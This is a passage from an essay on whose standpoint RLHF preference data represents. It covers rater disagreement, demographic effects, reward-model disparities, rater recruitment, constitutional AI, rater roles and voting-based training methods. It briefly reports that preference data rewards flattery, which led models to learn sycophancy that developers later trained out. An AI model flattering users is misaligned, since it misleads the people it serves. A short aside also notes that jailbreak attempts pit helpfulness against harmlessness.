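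Developers might respond by dropping inconsistent raters, but this can change the majority's verdict. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed it on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. This difference could partly be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a filter meant to remove noise would also remove many of the more permissive raters. Developers couldn't easily predict whom it would exclude, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency.

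People's general principles seem much steadier than their individual judgments. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of PRISM's participants back after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Most now used language models more often, yet 92% said the statement still reflected their preferences. Participants also talked with four models, then rated and ranked them in the same session. A person's ratings and ranking agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A substantial part of the disagreement between people on such a task would therefore remain even if everyone had the same tastes, so not all of it is evidence of different values.

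### Groups and individuals

Researchers often try to explain disagreement by raters' age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, and they do find differences between groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares how groups in the United States and Britain rank language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

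Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because models with nearly equal scores change places easily. When Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from PRISM, chance alone spread support fairly evenly among the top ten models. A better test is whether people agree more with others in their group than with people outside it.

*GRASP* (2023) applies this test to judgments about offensive social media posts. For each group, the study calculates one chance-corrected agreement score among its members and another between its members and everyone else.

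| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 30 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Aged over 50 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Women | 0.110 | 0.108 |

A group's agreement score with outsiders is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from a view of the posts common to everyone. If the group's members agree more with one another than with outsiders, the difference is roughly the share that comes from a view particular to that group. For people aged 18 to 30, the difference is less than one percentage point. Those aged 30 to 50 agreed with one another slightly less than with outsiders. By this estimate, about nine tenths of the variation comes from individual differences and noise. The calculation leaves out any tendency of a whole group to be stricter about everything.

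Group membership had more influence on the safety judgments in DICES. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was 1.07 for men and 1.14 for Latine raters. It was 1.26 for white men, so combinations of traits can matter more than single ones.

These results suggest that demographic groups are a poor guide to most disagreements. A method that protects the worst-served age or ethnic group would do little for people who disagree with most of their own group. In mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements to the frameworks they used rather than their demographics. But a small average effect can hide a large one on particular questions. Rich and poor students might agree about nearly every response from a college-admissions assistant and still disagree sharply about the Pell Grant.

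Fitting a model to each individual has brought only small gains so far, though it should capture differences that grouping raters misses. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one version of a language model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned each participant's tastes. The participants then compared the models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, the pooled version scored 4.3 points above the original model and the personalised version scored 5.8 points above it, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the individual.

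One explanation is that people's tastes are more alike than their disagreements suggest. Participants tended to prefer longer responses, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing an opening response by about 1.6. They also rewarded flattery, though they might not on reflection. Harsanyi distinguished true preferences from manifest ones for this reason. Another explanation is that the training data contained too little information about each person. PRISM contains a median of 19 comparisons per participant, and many of those judgments were noisy.

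The same experiment casts doubt on studies that use language models in place of people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played each participant using their profile. Its overall ranking of the four models was close to the human one. But given a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40% of the time. The simulated participants were also much more alike than the real ones. Experiments with artificial personas, such as those used to test the sign estimator and the groupwise guarantee, may therefore get the average about right while misrepresenting who disagrees with whom.

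### What reward models do with a divided vote

Reward models trained on real votes don't give divided pairs smaller gaps in scores, although in theory the logistic loss should produce them, as it did with the panicking presenter's two replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether pairs that strongly divided raters could be distinguished from other pairs by their smaller gaps. Random guessing would be right half the time. Bradley–Terry models trained on every vote were right 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2.

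This is probably because these models were trained on only a few votes per pair and had to generalise from the text. If detailed answers usually win, a model may learn to score them well above brief ones, even for requests on which raters disagree about length. Developers can make this worse by removing pairs with high disagreement, as the published version of HelpSteer2 does, because a reward model trained on the remaining data has fewer chances to learn which questions are contentious. A policy trained against such scores will favour one side of a dispute as firmly as it favours a response that everyone prefers.

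In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran nine publicly available reward models on PRISM's responses and measured how often each model preferred the same response as the participant. For each trait, they then calculated the gap between the groups that a model matched best and worst.

| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap | Models with a statistically significant difference |
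|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points | 8 |
| Proficiency in English | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 |

The differences by ethnicity, location and religion are too consistent to be chance, but the size of the gaps is less reliable. When there are many groups and some are small, the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups tends to be large even if the model treats them all alike. One model had a gap of 10.1 points for religion that was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a model might match one group less often because its members asked harder questions or rated less consistently. The study shows that these reward models predict some groups' choices better than others', but not how much of the difference comes from favouring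 one group's values.

### Scores with a spread

A reward model could represent disagreement by giving each response a range of scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for this called distributional preference learning. One version predicts an average score for each response and a spread around it. A wide spread means the judgment depends on hidden context, such as the rater's identity.

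The method also produces a figure called explained variance, the share of variation in scores that the responses account for. If hidden context made no difference, it would be 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. Explained variance was 0.89 and 0.77 when they trained on each criterion separately. When they pooled the two, it was 0.53, so nearly half of the variation in the pooled data came from something other than the responses.

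A developer can use the spread to make a chatbot more cautious. Some attempts to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply set helpfulness against harmlessness, so the reply scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Penalising responses with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer such replies.

The pooled result shows that the method can detect a mixture of two very different questions, but disagreement among people answering the same question is harder to detect. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it distinguished pairs that divided raters from the rest 55% and 57% of the time, and it was worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which response raters preferred. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred a response, raised those figures to 62% and 58% without losing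 accuracy. Part of the difficulty is that single anonymous votes can look the same whether raters are split into two camps or are individually unsure.

### How strongly raters feel

Harsanyi's observer needs to know how much each person stands to gain or lose, which most datasets don't measure. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come closer than most, because their raters could show whether one response was slightly or significantly better. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. These pairs make up just over a quarter of MultiPref's disputes and more than 60% of HelpSteer2's. However, the two datasets used different scales, and a HelpSteer2 preference counted as significant if a rater's scores for the two responses were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

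PRISM's sliders record finer differences than simple choices do, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues warn that the scores are harder to compare between people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay each week for each model. On average, participants said they would pay $0.33 more for the pooled model than for the original, and $0.43 more for the personalised one. The payments were hypothetical, and the amounts are also hard to compare between people because the participants lived in 52 countries, where a dollar a week is trivial for some and noticeable for others.

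The measures also conflict with one another. Ratings and bids identified the same favourite model 72% of the time, but people's stated preferences matched which model they spoke to first, or how much they wrote to it, only 30% to 39% of the time. All of these measure how much someone likes a response or a model, which can be very different from how much it affects their life. For example, a rater may think one recipe is much better than another without intending to cook either.

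## Who are the raters, and whose standpoint are they asked to take?

Developers decide whom to ask for ratings and what to ask them. They could ask which reply the rater would like to receive, which one most users would like, or which one fits the company's guidelines. The reward model is fitted the same way in each case, so some of its apparent impartiality, or lack of it, comes from choices developers made before collecting any ratings.

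### Two pipelines from 2022

Most public information about raters is several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about training their language models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, but the detailed accounts of raters date from 2022 and 2023. The table compares OpenAI's account of InstructGPT with Anthropic's account of its helpful-and-harmless data, using details from *Decoding Alignment* and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026).

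| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | About 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI | Workers in the United States from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, later also from Upwork |
| Screening | Agreement with the researchers' own answers, with a soft cutoff at 75% | Varied and sophisticated conversations, with no test of agreement |
| Make-up | 53% Southeast Asian, 17% American, 75% under 35 | 68% white, about 80% aged 45 or under |
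| Prompts | Mostly from OpenAI's customers | From the raters themselves |
| Meaning of the criteria | Written guidelines, with researchers answering questions in a shared chat room | Mostly left to the raters |

Both groups were highly educated. About 90% of OpenAI's raters and more than 70% of Anthropic's had degrees.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

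Screening raters for agreement with the developers can change a vote considerably. In an invented example, 60 of 100 applicants prefer warm replies to people like the panicking presenter, as do the developers, and the other 40 prefer blunt ones. The developers accept anyone who matches their answers on at least 15 of 20 test comparisons. If applicants who like warmth match the developers 90% of the time and the others 70% of the time, about 99% of the first group pass but only 42% of the second. Support for the warm reply rises from 60% among the applicants to 78% among the raters, and the fitted reward gap between the two replies triples, from 0.41 to 1.27. The reward model then counts every accepted rater's judgment equally. OpenAI used its cutoff alongside other criteria, but any test of agreement will have some effect of this kind if the test questions are related to the raters' tastes.

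Anthropic avoided that filter, but it selected people for sophisticated conversation, which probably favours some kinds of rater too. Its raters also wrote the prompts, so they chose the topics. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies. At OpenAI, people who weren't customers had little influence over which questions the raters saw.

### What developers disclose now

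Later documents contain much less information about raters. Meta reported in 2023 that it had collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who they were. It described testing applicants' reading, writing and agreement with its guidelines on sensitive topics, though these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects on Gemini, but did not say which ones. Anthropic wrote in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside companies manage the workers who choose between responses. Chalkidis found nothing about raters in OpenAI's 2025 document on GPT-5.

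This is part of a wider decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that 13 AI companies disclosed less overall in 2025, and attributes the differences between them mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency. Scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The index covers much more than raters, and comparisons with earlier years are rough because its criteria changed in 2025.

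Lambert, writing in September 2026, describes how developers buy preference data. The developer and a data company agree on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. A contract of about $500,000 might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. They calibrate the work in the first weeks, and the developer usually discards more of the early batches than of the later ones. This is one researcher's account, not a laboratory's disclosure, but it suggests that developers still adjust raters' judgments during collection.

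Developers have meanwhile published more about the standards they want their models to meet. OpenAI has released a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has released and updated a constitution for Claude. But Lambert points out that nobody outside the companies knows how these principles translate into instructions for raters.

### When a model does the rating

A language model applying written principles can also replace the human rater. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model receives a prompt, two responses and a principle drawn from a list, and picks the response that better fits the principle. The developers then train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human ones. Anthropic drew some of the principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

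A newer method uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts from different cultures, and the rubric treats the number of artefacts as a hard rule and clear writing as a softer principle. A language model often both writes and applies the rubric.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas a model's judgments are consistent but biased. For example, models tend to prefer their own responses to other models' responses. More human raters can average out individual errors and may bring in other points of view. Asking one model a thousand times does neither, because any bias it has affects every answer. High agreement among AI raters is therefore poor evidence that the people affected would agree.

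AI raters have not completely replaced people. Lambert describes research in which developers send the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. If the difficult comparisons include the ones where people's values conflict, a small number of human raters could still strongly influence how the reward model resolves those conflicts.

### What is a rater's judgment for?

Whether any of these choices is a mistake depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every response. Under the evidence model, raters help the designers learn something, such as a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, even if the designers disagree.

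| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' answers | Treat it as noise and take the majority |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether raters agree with one another | Usually take the majority |
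| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Don't test for agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Don't test for agreement | Decide what would be fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

The question put to raters should match their role. "Which best fits company policy?" suits the extension role, while asking whether most people would find a reply offensive suits raters who provide evidence about a community. For raters with authority, Coyne suggests asking whether the system should be able to produce the reply at all.

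Coyne places InstructGPT under extension and Anthropic's 2022 data under evidence. Under extension, the unusual make-up of OpenAI's forty raters is not in itself a defect, because the designers wanted people who would reproduce their judgments, and a representative sample of the public might have done that less well. These raters would be a poor source of evidence about public opinion, and they would have no claim to authority, because nobody chose them to represent anyone.

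Real pipelines mix the roles. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech sensitive for different groups, which treats them as a source of evidence. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with their raters on Slack, which probably made the raters' judgments less independent. Some combinations are reasonable, as with a jury, which has authority partly because it is likely to find the truth. But Coyne argues that extension and authority are incompatible, since a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with it can't also present the rest as independent representatives of the public. A company that did so could appear to share responsibility for its model's behaviour while still controlling that behaviour.

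Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. A company could decide its chatbot's tone itself, ask experts about drug doses, consult a community about offensive language, and let a representative group decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. This is sensible, but someone must still decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, as when a reply is accurate but offensive. Coyne acknowledges that the same three roles are available for that decision.

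### Judging whether a reply is helpful

Harsanyi's observer combines what people want for their own lives, but raters usually answer a different question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that they report whether something is a good response by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. A rater who finds comforting words cloying can still judge that the warm reply would help the panicking presenter more.

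The paper separates three things that researchers often call preferences. Welfare preferences concern only a person's own life. All-things-considered preferences also reflect moral and social reasons. Elicited preferences are whatever answers a training method collects. In the paper's example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers might fairly measure how much users would enjoy the model, but it leaves out the copyright holders and wouldn't show whether the model ought to write the stories.

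A judgment of helpfulness is neither a personal nor an ethical preference in Harsanyi's sense. To see how much the difference matters, suppose 100 raters are typical of a chatbot's users. Sixty would each gain 1 unit of utility from the warm reply instead of the blunt one, and forty would each lose 3. All of them know these figures and answer exactly the question they are asked.

| Question to the raters | Votes for the warm reply |
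|---|---|
| Which reply would you rather receive? | 60 |
| Which reply would most users rather receive? | 100 |
| Which reply would you choose if you had an equal chance of being any user? | 0 |
| Which reply better fits the guideline "comfort anxious users"? | 100 |

The first question collects personal preferences. The third collects ethical ones, and every rater chooses the blunt reply because the warm one lowers average utility by 0.6. If raters could answer the third question accurately, pooling would follow Harsanyi's standard on this pair, because they would have added up the gains and losses before voting. The logistic loss limits the influence of strong preferences, but that could then do no harm. Real raters, however, don't know how much everyone stands to gain or lose, and Chalkidis describes no developer that asks them to choose as if they might be any user.

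The second and fourth questions are closer to ordinary practice. The warm reply wins unanimously on both, although forty users would much rather have the blunt one. High agreement among raters could therefore mean that they understood the instructions, even though the users they were judging for were divided.

If raters are judging against a standard, giving every rater equal weight may also be the wrong kind of impartiality. Suppose only a few raters recognise an antisemitic trope. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more weight to people harmed by such material, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. This needn't favour their interests over anyone else's, any more than asking a doctor about a drug favours doctors.

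This account probably describes the task better than it describes every rater's answer. OpenAI instructed raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that raters could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own view or their community's view. Some may simply choose the reply they like. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Pooled data could contain all these kinds of answer, so the question each rater was answering becomes hidden context.

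### The rater as a bystander

A rater who judges a reply to someone else's question resembles Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Harsanyi cited Smith as a forerunner of his own observer. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, argues that recent philosophers have misread the spectator as an imaginary being. In most passages where Smith uses the phrase, he means an ordinary person watching a dispute between strangers, with nothing at stake in it.

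Frazer calls this person's impartiality natural, because it takes no effort. People whose own interests are involved need artificial impartiality, which means trying to see the dispute from a position that isn't theirs. Rawls's veil of ignorance is Frazer's main example of artificial impartiality. Natural impartiality can also come from real ignorance. Reviewers of an academic article don't have to imagine that they don't know the author if the journal has removed the author's name.

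The comparison is accurate in several ways. A contractor who reads the panicking presenter's message will never meet the presenter and has no stake in how the talk goes. If the developers hide which model wrote each reply, the contractor can't favour a model by name. This is impartiality between strangers, and it requires neither Harsanyi's equal chance nor Rawls's veil. It also explains how pooled judgments can be reasonable when no rater has attempted a difficult moral exercise.

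But Smith's bystander watches a dispute, and a rater usually sees only one user's question. In the college-admissions example, a rater might compare two replies to a well-off student and prefer the one that leaves out the Pell Grant. Nothing on the screen would show that many such choices could lead the assistant to omit the grant when a poorer student asks. The rater could be perfectly impartial between the two groups without considering the conflict between them.

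People with nothing at stake can still be biased. Frazer accepts that spectators can take a liking to one side for no good reason. A group of young graduates may share assumptions about religion, money or family that none of them notices, and hiding names won't remove those assumptions.

Raters also have an interest in keeping their jobs. If developers reject people who disagree with them, a rater has a reason to guess what the developers want. Frazer warns that someone involved in a dispute may present an ally as an impartial spectator, and a developer has its own interest in how a chatbot behaves. A better test of raters' impartiality is whether they can disagree with the company without losing work. Anthropic's 2022 raters, whom the company didn't filter by agreement, came closer to passing this test than OpenAI's.

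### Judging a machine or the people who program it

Even a well-informed bystander may answer differently depending on whose conduct they are judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway mine train is about to kill the four miners on board. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four cases.

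| Whom participants judged | Should divert the train | May divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman at the scene | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| A repair robot | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| The engineers, deciding how to program the robot | 65.3% | 62.9% |

The clearest difference is between the robot and the engineers. Support for diverting the train was 13.4 percentage points lower when participants considered what the engineers should program the robot to do than when they considered what the robot should do (p = 0.001). The evidence that people judge the engineers by a different standard from the repairman is weaker, with a gap of 7.8 points on the same question (p = 0.058).

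Chen and Xie offer two explanations, which the experiment can't separate. Participants may have thought that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a rule for all future cases. Or they may have objected to letting a machine make such a decision at all, as some said in their written comments.

The first explanation applies to reward models. A rater compares two replies in one conversation, but the developer uses that comparison to set a rule for millions of later conversations. The rater's question is therefore like the one about the robot, while the developer's decision is like the engineers'. If we treated the percentages as votes between two responses, the fitted gap in favour of diverting the train would be 1.31 for the robot and 0.63 for the engineers. The majority would favour diverting the train in both cases, but a similar shift could reverse the majority's choice on a more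 evenly divided question.

The study used one artificial dilemma about life and death, and all the participants lived in the United States. Chen and Xie didn't tell them whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People might judge engineers less strictly if they had trained the robot on data, which is closer to how developers train a chatbot. The study gives developers a reason to test both questions, but it doesn't show how much the answers would differ for ordinary replies.

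### Is the standpoint the developer's?

Developers choose the raters, the prompts and the criteria, so one might conclude that a reward model is only as impartial as its developer and that the raters add little. OpenAI's description of InstructGPT supports this view. The researchers told raters to prioritize helpfulness when judging the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They could change these priorities without changing the raters.

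The criteria have also changed little. Chalkidis found that all five companies use versions of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, criteria that trace back to a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers. The researchers chose these three partly for being "simple and memorable". In most of the documents, no one outside the company helped choose the objectives.

But Chalkidis also concludes that raters keep substantial discretion, although instructions and training influence how they use it. A guideline can require helpfulness to anxious users without settling whether a particular reply is too gentle. OpenAI's raters still disagreed fairly often, even after screening and with researchers available to answer questions. Some of that disagreement was surely carelessness, but it also suggests that the instructions left many comparisons to their judgment.

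Qualities the developers didn't want are better evidence of the raters' influence. Lambert notes that preference data often favor long answers and flattery, which usually fall outside the criteria in the instructions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. If raters had merely applied the developers' judgment, models would have been less likely to learn from the raters' data a habit that developers then had to remove.

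The claim is stronger for AI raters. A developer can rewrite a principle and have a model judge every comparison again, with no contractors to retrain or replace. But the developer doesn't fully control those judgments, because the model's interpretation of a word like "harmful" comes largely from its training text. Coyne therefore treats constitutional AI as a mixture, in which the principles extend the designers' judgment and the model's reading of them may reflect how a wider community uses the words.

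The developer is something like a sports league that writes the rules and hires the referees. Referees have to decide many close calls, and they can apply a rule impartially even if the rule itself is unfair. OpenAI asked its 2022 raters to flag replies that would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The raters could apply that criterion evenly to every user, even though it partly serves the interests of companies that want to sell such assistants.

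The developer's influence on the standpoint raters take probably varies from one comparison to the next. It should be greatest where the guidelines are specific, as with requests for dangerous information, and least on matters of tone that the guidelines hardly cover. Developers could measure this influence by giving similar groups of raters different instructions for the same responses and comparing their votes. Coyne lists the effect of instructions on raters' judgments among the questions that still need empirical work.

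## Can training be made to follow a chosen standard of impartiality?

Changing the guidelines isn't enough to make training follow Harsanyi's or Rawls's standard, because pooled votes don't contain the information needed to apply either one. Some researchers would collect more information from each rater. Others would keep the votes but combine them differently, or have people agree on principles before anyone rates a response.

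### Two answers from the same person

Suppose people in two towns care about the tone and length of replies. In Alton, half want warm, long replies and half want blunt, short ones. In Barton, half want warm, short replies and half want blunt, long ones. If each person answers only one question, about either tone or length, both towns split 50–50 on each question. If each person answers both, the towns' answers differ, because everyone who picks warm also picks long in Alton and short in Barton.

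Asking people to choose between a warm, long reply and a blunt, short one wouldn't distinguish the towns either, because votes would split 50–50 both in Alton, which has two camps, and in Barton, where residents are indifferent.

The difference matters under some standards but not others. If each person gets 1 unit of utility for a quality they want and −1 for its opposite, a warm, long reply gives half of Alton 2 units and the other half −2, while everyone in Barton gets 0. Average utility is 0 in both towns, so Harsanyi's observer doesn't need to know which town is which, but anyone who cares about inequality or the worst-off does.

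*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It describes each response by a list of features and each person by the weights they put on those features. One comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, and two are enough to find the whole distribution.

The average is recoverable because the pairs of replies vary. A rater who cares mostly about warmth picks the warmer reply in nearly every pair, while one who cares about it only a little picks the warmer reply mainly when the two are otherwise close. But raters with exactly opposite weights cancel out in single votes, so we can't tell from single votes how many of them there are. They don't cancel out if we look at pairs of answers from the same rater. Alton's two camps, for example, disagree about everything, but both link warmth with length, and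 that link remains when the camps' paired answers are combined.

This is compatible with the proof that anonymous votes can't always identify the response with the highest average utility, because Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size. Under that assumption, a well-off student who hardly minds reading about the Pell Grant must care more about something else, such as tone. This settles the comparison between people by convention, since it gives each person's preferences the same total strength. The proofs also assume that researchers can find a pair of responses to isolate any combination of features, which would be hard with real text.

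Asking raters to choose among three responses works for a similar reason, since it shows that one person prefers the favourite to both of the others. Suppose half of a population ranks red, green, blue and the other half ranks them in reverse, so green is always in the middle. In a second population, half rank red, blue, green and the other half rank them in reverse, so blue is always in the middle. Every pair of colours splits 50–50 in both populations. But if we ask people for their favourite of the three, nobody in the first population picks green and nobody in the second picks blue.

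*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that rankings of three or more responses can identify the types of preference in a population, but comparisons of two can't, however many people take part. InstructGPT's raters ranked several replies at once, which supplied this kind of information, but standard fitting discards it by splitting each ranking into pairs and treating them separately.

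Ge and colleagues prove that asking each person one graded question, whether they strongly prefer A to B, also identifies the whole distribution for almost any definition of "strongly". The question separates people in opposed camps, who report strong preferences, from indifferent people, who don't. Letting people call a tie could work in much the same way, provided they do so whenever their preference is weaker than some fixed threshold. Halpern and colleagues note that response times might supply a similar signal without an extra question. But all these methods require raters to share a scale, and one rater may call a preference strong when another would call it slight.

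We can still learn only differences in utility from the answers to questions of this kind, so they cannot be used to identify who is worst off. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a standard that avoids this problem. They sort raters into types, train a model for each, and then look for a single policy that minimises the largest regret, which is the most that any type loses compared with its own best outcome.

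In the example with three types of reader and three lengths of summary, always giving the medium summary leaves the readers who love short or long summaries with a regret of 3. Alternating evenly between short and long leaves them with a regret of 2 and the third type with a regret of 1, so the largest regret is smaller. This would be true even if one type were much worse off whichever summary it received. Minimising the largest regret therefore protects whoever has the largest complaint about the policy, who may not be the person Rawls would call least advantaged. It still requires a common unit for comparing regret between readers.

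### A game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback uses ordinary comparisons but does not give each reply a single score. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly drawn rater picks the better reply. Training looks for the policy with the highest chance of winning against its toughest opponent, usually by having a model compete with versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment would beat it on average.

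The rule differs most from others when majorities form a cycle. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 30 rank red over blue over green, 40 rank blue over green over red, and 30 rank green over red over blue.

| Contest | Votes | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 60–40 | 20 |
| Blue against green | 70–30 | 40 |
| Green against red | 70–30 | 40 |

Let a policy answer red, blue and green with probabilities r, b and g. To be unbeatable, it must at least break even against an opponent that always gives the same answer:

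- Against blue, it gains 20 whenever it answers red and loses 40 whenever it answers green, so 20r must be at least 40g.
- Against red, it gains 40 with green and loses 20 with blue, so 40g must be at least 20b.
- Against green, it gains 40 with blue and loses 40 with red, so b must be at least r.

All three hold only if r = b = 2g. The policy therefore answers red 40% of the time, blue 40% and green 20%. Pooling would rank blue first, green second and red last. If the colours start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a policy trained on the pooled scores would answer blue about 75% of the time and red 5%, although 60% of voters prefer red to blue.

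Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons. In the five-person colour vote, the model answered red nearly always after standard training and blue, the majority's favourite, after self-play. When they removed green from the options, the standard model switched to blue and the self-play model still answered blue. When the preferences formed a balanced cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the standard model answered green. The test used one prompt with three one-word answers, so it checks the theory but provides little evidence about ordinary conversations.

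Nash learning treats majorities fairly in the sense that it gives all the probability to a response that beats every other in a majority vote, and doesn't pick a winner arbitrarily when no such response exists. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, though Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can.

But the game uses the same votes as pooling, which don't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. In the population where 70% gain a little and 30% lose a lot, the option narrowly wins the vote, so the unpenalised policy chooses it every time. A group of 49% that disagreed with the rest about everything would never get the reply it wanted, whereas pooling with β at 1 would give it that reply 49% of the time. Nash learning achieves the lowest worst-case loss of average utility possible with such votes, but it doesn't necessarily maximise the average,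 and it gives no priority to the worst-off.

### Maximising welfare with a limit on harm

A developer who has a welfare standard in mind could optimise it directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues begin by fitting each rater's feature weights to that rater's own choices, which requires a record of who made each judgment. They then measure what a model does for each person, compared with a coin toss between the two responses on offer:

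welfare of person i = average over questions of [uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)] × [model's probability of A − ½].

The paper summarises all these effects in one list, called the model's impact, which shows how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. A person's welfare is the sum of the entries in this list, each multiplied by that person's weight for that feature. Because welfare is a weighted sum, finding the impact with the highest average welfare is a standard problem in linear optimisation, and a limit on harm to any person is one more linear constraint.

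Suppose half of a chatbot's questions turn on tone and half on length, and there are three users.

| | Gain from warm instead of blunt | Gain from long instead of short |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4 | 1 |
| Quentin | 4 | 1 |
| Rosa | −5 | −3 |

Average utility is highest when the model always gives warm, short replies. This leaves Priya and Quentin each 0.75 better off than a coin toss would, and Rosa 0.5 worse off, for an average gain of 0.33. If nobody may do worse than under the coin toss, the best model still always gives short replies but makes only 80% of them warm. Rosa then breaks even, Priya and Quentin each gain 0.35, and the average gain falls to 0.23. The same compromise results from counting Rosa's welfare 1.6 times, which makes the gains and losses from warmth cancel out.

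This standard resembles the restricted utility that Rawls discussed, though the floor only limits how much a model can harm someone and doesn't guarantee anyone a decent life. Developers could also raise the floor to the highest level everyone can reach at once, then maximise the average while keeping everyone at or above it, which gives maximin priority over the average. But they can't protect everyone when preferences are directly opposed on a single question, because a floor of zero then forces a coin toss.

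Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several floors using the preferences of 2,387 raters from Community Alignment. Without a floor, some people were worse off than under random choice, whether the researchers maximised average welfare, pooled the votes or let a random rater decide. The floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and tighter floors reduced it more. A small number of people accounted for most of the reduction.

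That last result calls for caution because the people whose preferences, when accommodated, lower others' welfare most might include some whose preferences the model estimated badly. When the researchers split each rater's data in half and calculated people's effects on one another's welfare from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39.

### When raters exaggerate

Once strong preferences count for more, people have a reason to overstate them. Suppose the developer converts Ann's and Bob's reports into Bradley–Terry choice rates and averages them. Ann prefers the warm reply by 1 unit and Bob prefers the blunt one by 1, so their rates for choosing the warm reply are 73% and 27%, and the model gives it half the time. If Ann claims a gap of 3, her rate rises to 95% and the model gives the warm reply 61% of the time. If Bob then claims a gap of 3 as well, the model returns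 to 50%, and the developer no longer knows how much either of them cares.

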